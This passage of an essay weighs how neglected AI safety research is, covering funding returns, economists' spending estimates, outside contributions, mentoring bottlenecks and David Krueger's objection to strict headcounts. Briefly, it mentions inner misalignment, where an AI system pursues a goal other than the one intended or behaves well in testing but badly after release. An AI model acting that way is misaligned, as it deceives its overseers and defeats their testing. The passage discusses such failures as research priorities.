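Sadoff considers a 1% reduction negligible and argues that the money should go to problems such as tuberculosis. But if AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, cutting that risk by 1% would lower the chance by a tenth of a percentage point, which would save about 8 million of the world's 8 billion people on average. That would be an excellent result for a few tens of millions of dollars. However, nobody measured the 10% or the 1%, and Sadoff's stronger objection is that people can use numbers that no evidence could correct to give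 speculative risks priority.

The logarithm itself also fails for very small fields. As F approaches zero, the formula gives the next dollar a value that grows without limit, although $1,000 can't pay for a laboratory or a month of a researcher's time. A new field may need several groups that can check each other's work before extra money achieves much. The formula is more believable for a field that already has hundreds of researchers, as AI safety did by 2022.

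Economists can estimate how much a society should spend instead of arguing from small budgets. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), the economist Charles Jones starts from the $10 million at which US regulators generally value a life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $86,000. If spending could remove a tenth of that risk, it would be worth up to $10,000 per person, or 12% of a year's output. Jones estimates that the US should spend at least 1% of its output, which is almost $300 billion a year. This estimate depends on how well the spending works, so anyone who doubts that money can reduce the risk will reject it too.

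### When other people's work already helps

The formula should also count relevant work done outside the field. If that work is worth E dollars to the field, an extra dollar does k / (F + E) good. For example, if AI safety had $50 million of its own and universities contributed work worth another $40 million, its advantage over a $10 billion field with the same k would fall from 200 to 111. If the outside work were worth $540 million, the advantage would be 17.

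Todd pointed out that other fields get outside help too, so E belongs in both budgets. Hilton argued that the two cases differ because much policy work on ordinary pandemics also helps against pandemics that could end civilisation, whereas much work on less extreme harms from AI isn't that relevant to existential risk. If he is right, the strict count leaves out little relevant work on AI but would leave out a lot on pandemics.

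He may be right about research on bias in face classifiers. Interpretability and methods for making models follow instructions are harder to dismiss, because researchers worried about extinction use the same techniques as everyone else.

Outside help also varies within AI safety. Barnes expects companies to pay for human feedback and some interpretability, since both help them sell products. He is more concerned about inner misalignment, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its makers trained it to pursue. He considers this problem, and theoretical work on whether advanced systems would seek power, more neglected than outer misalignment, in which the chosen goal is itself wrong.

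The interviewer objected that a company would also lose money if its product behaved well in testing but badly after release. Barnes agreed that the difference in incentives might not be so large, but said that in practice companies spent most of their effort elsewhere. If so, a field-wide ratio is too coarse for donors, who need to know how much funding a particular kind of work receives. A grant for theory may have a very small F, while one for work that copies a company's product research may add little.

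### Is the field short of money or people?

Extra funding achieves little if nobody suitable is available to spend it. When a reader asked why so few people worked on AI safety after a decade of attention, Hilton named mentoring as one bottleneck. The field had barely existed ten years earlier, so it had very few senior people to train newcomers. Suppose 50 researchers can each supervise four trainees, and each trainee costs $100,000 a year. The field can usefully spend $20 million a year on training, and another $10 million would achieve nothing until more people can supervise.

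Applications for grants and training places suggest that plenty of people wanted to work on AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund approved roughly a fifth of the applications it received between May 2023 and March 2024, and the MATS training programme (then called SERI MATS) also turned away most applicants. The fund's median AI safety grant was about $25,000, so another $1 million could have paid for about 40 more grants of that size.

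A low acceptance rate can't show whether those 40 grants would have been worth making. A fund that approves 20 out of 100 applications is short of money if the next 20 are nearly as good, but short of good projects if they are much worse. The National Science Foundation's main graduate scholarship accepts about 16% of applicants, and we can't infer from that whether American science lacks money or talent. MATS may also reject applicants because no mentor has time for another trainee, which more grants to trainees would not fix.

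Better evidence would be the fund's scores for the applications it narrowly rejected, or the later work of rejected applicants who got funding elsewhere. Without such evidence, the acceptance rates show only that demand for places and grants was high.

Money also became less scarce after 2023. Donors gave at least four times as much in 2025 as in 2024. If k had stayed the same, an extra dollar in 2025 would have done at most a quarter as much good as one in 2024. More capable AI may have raised k, and new mentors may have made it easier to spend the money well. Even so, the $50 million figure for 2020 is too out of date to use for judging a donation today.

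### Krueger's objection to a strict count

The number of people who work "directly" on existential risk can influence who joins the field. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, raised this in a comment on *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*. He thought emphasising neglect this way could do more harm than good.

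Krueger argued that a strict count encourages an "us-vs-them" attitude and leaves out many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from that of the people it includes. He thought it also implied more knowledge than anyone has, because researchers disagree about what would reduce the risk. Some of the agreement among them, he added, may come from a small community whose members influence each other. He saw more AI researchers independently becoming worried about powerful AI, and he wanted to welcome them rather than tell them they didn't count.

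Hilton had already explained that he counted strictly because he was estimating how many people worked on one specific problem, and he accepted that people outside the count also did relevant work. He thought AI safety was hugely neglected outside effective altruism, so new organisations were likely to come from the movement. He estimated that the movement had up to 10,000 engaged members, of whom 1,000 to 2,000 focused on existential risk or the long-term future, and he found it impressive that so many of them already worked on AI.

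The strict count suits a charity that wants to know how many people are trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. Krueger's point is stronger when the count is used as evidence for the value of one more researcher. A method for detecting deception in a model works equally well, and is as easy for the next researcher to build on, whether its inventor fears extinction or wants a reliable product. Leaving out inventors who only want a reliable product makes the field look more neglected than it is.

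The opposite mistake is to count everyone who works on reliable AI, including people whose methods would fail on systems more capable than their designers. Krueger proposed working out which kinds of research help most against existential risk and seeking agreement on this beyond the existing community. Estimators could then decide whom to count based on their research, without guessing at their motives.
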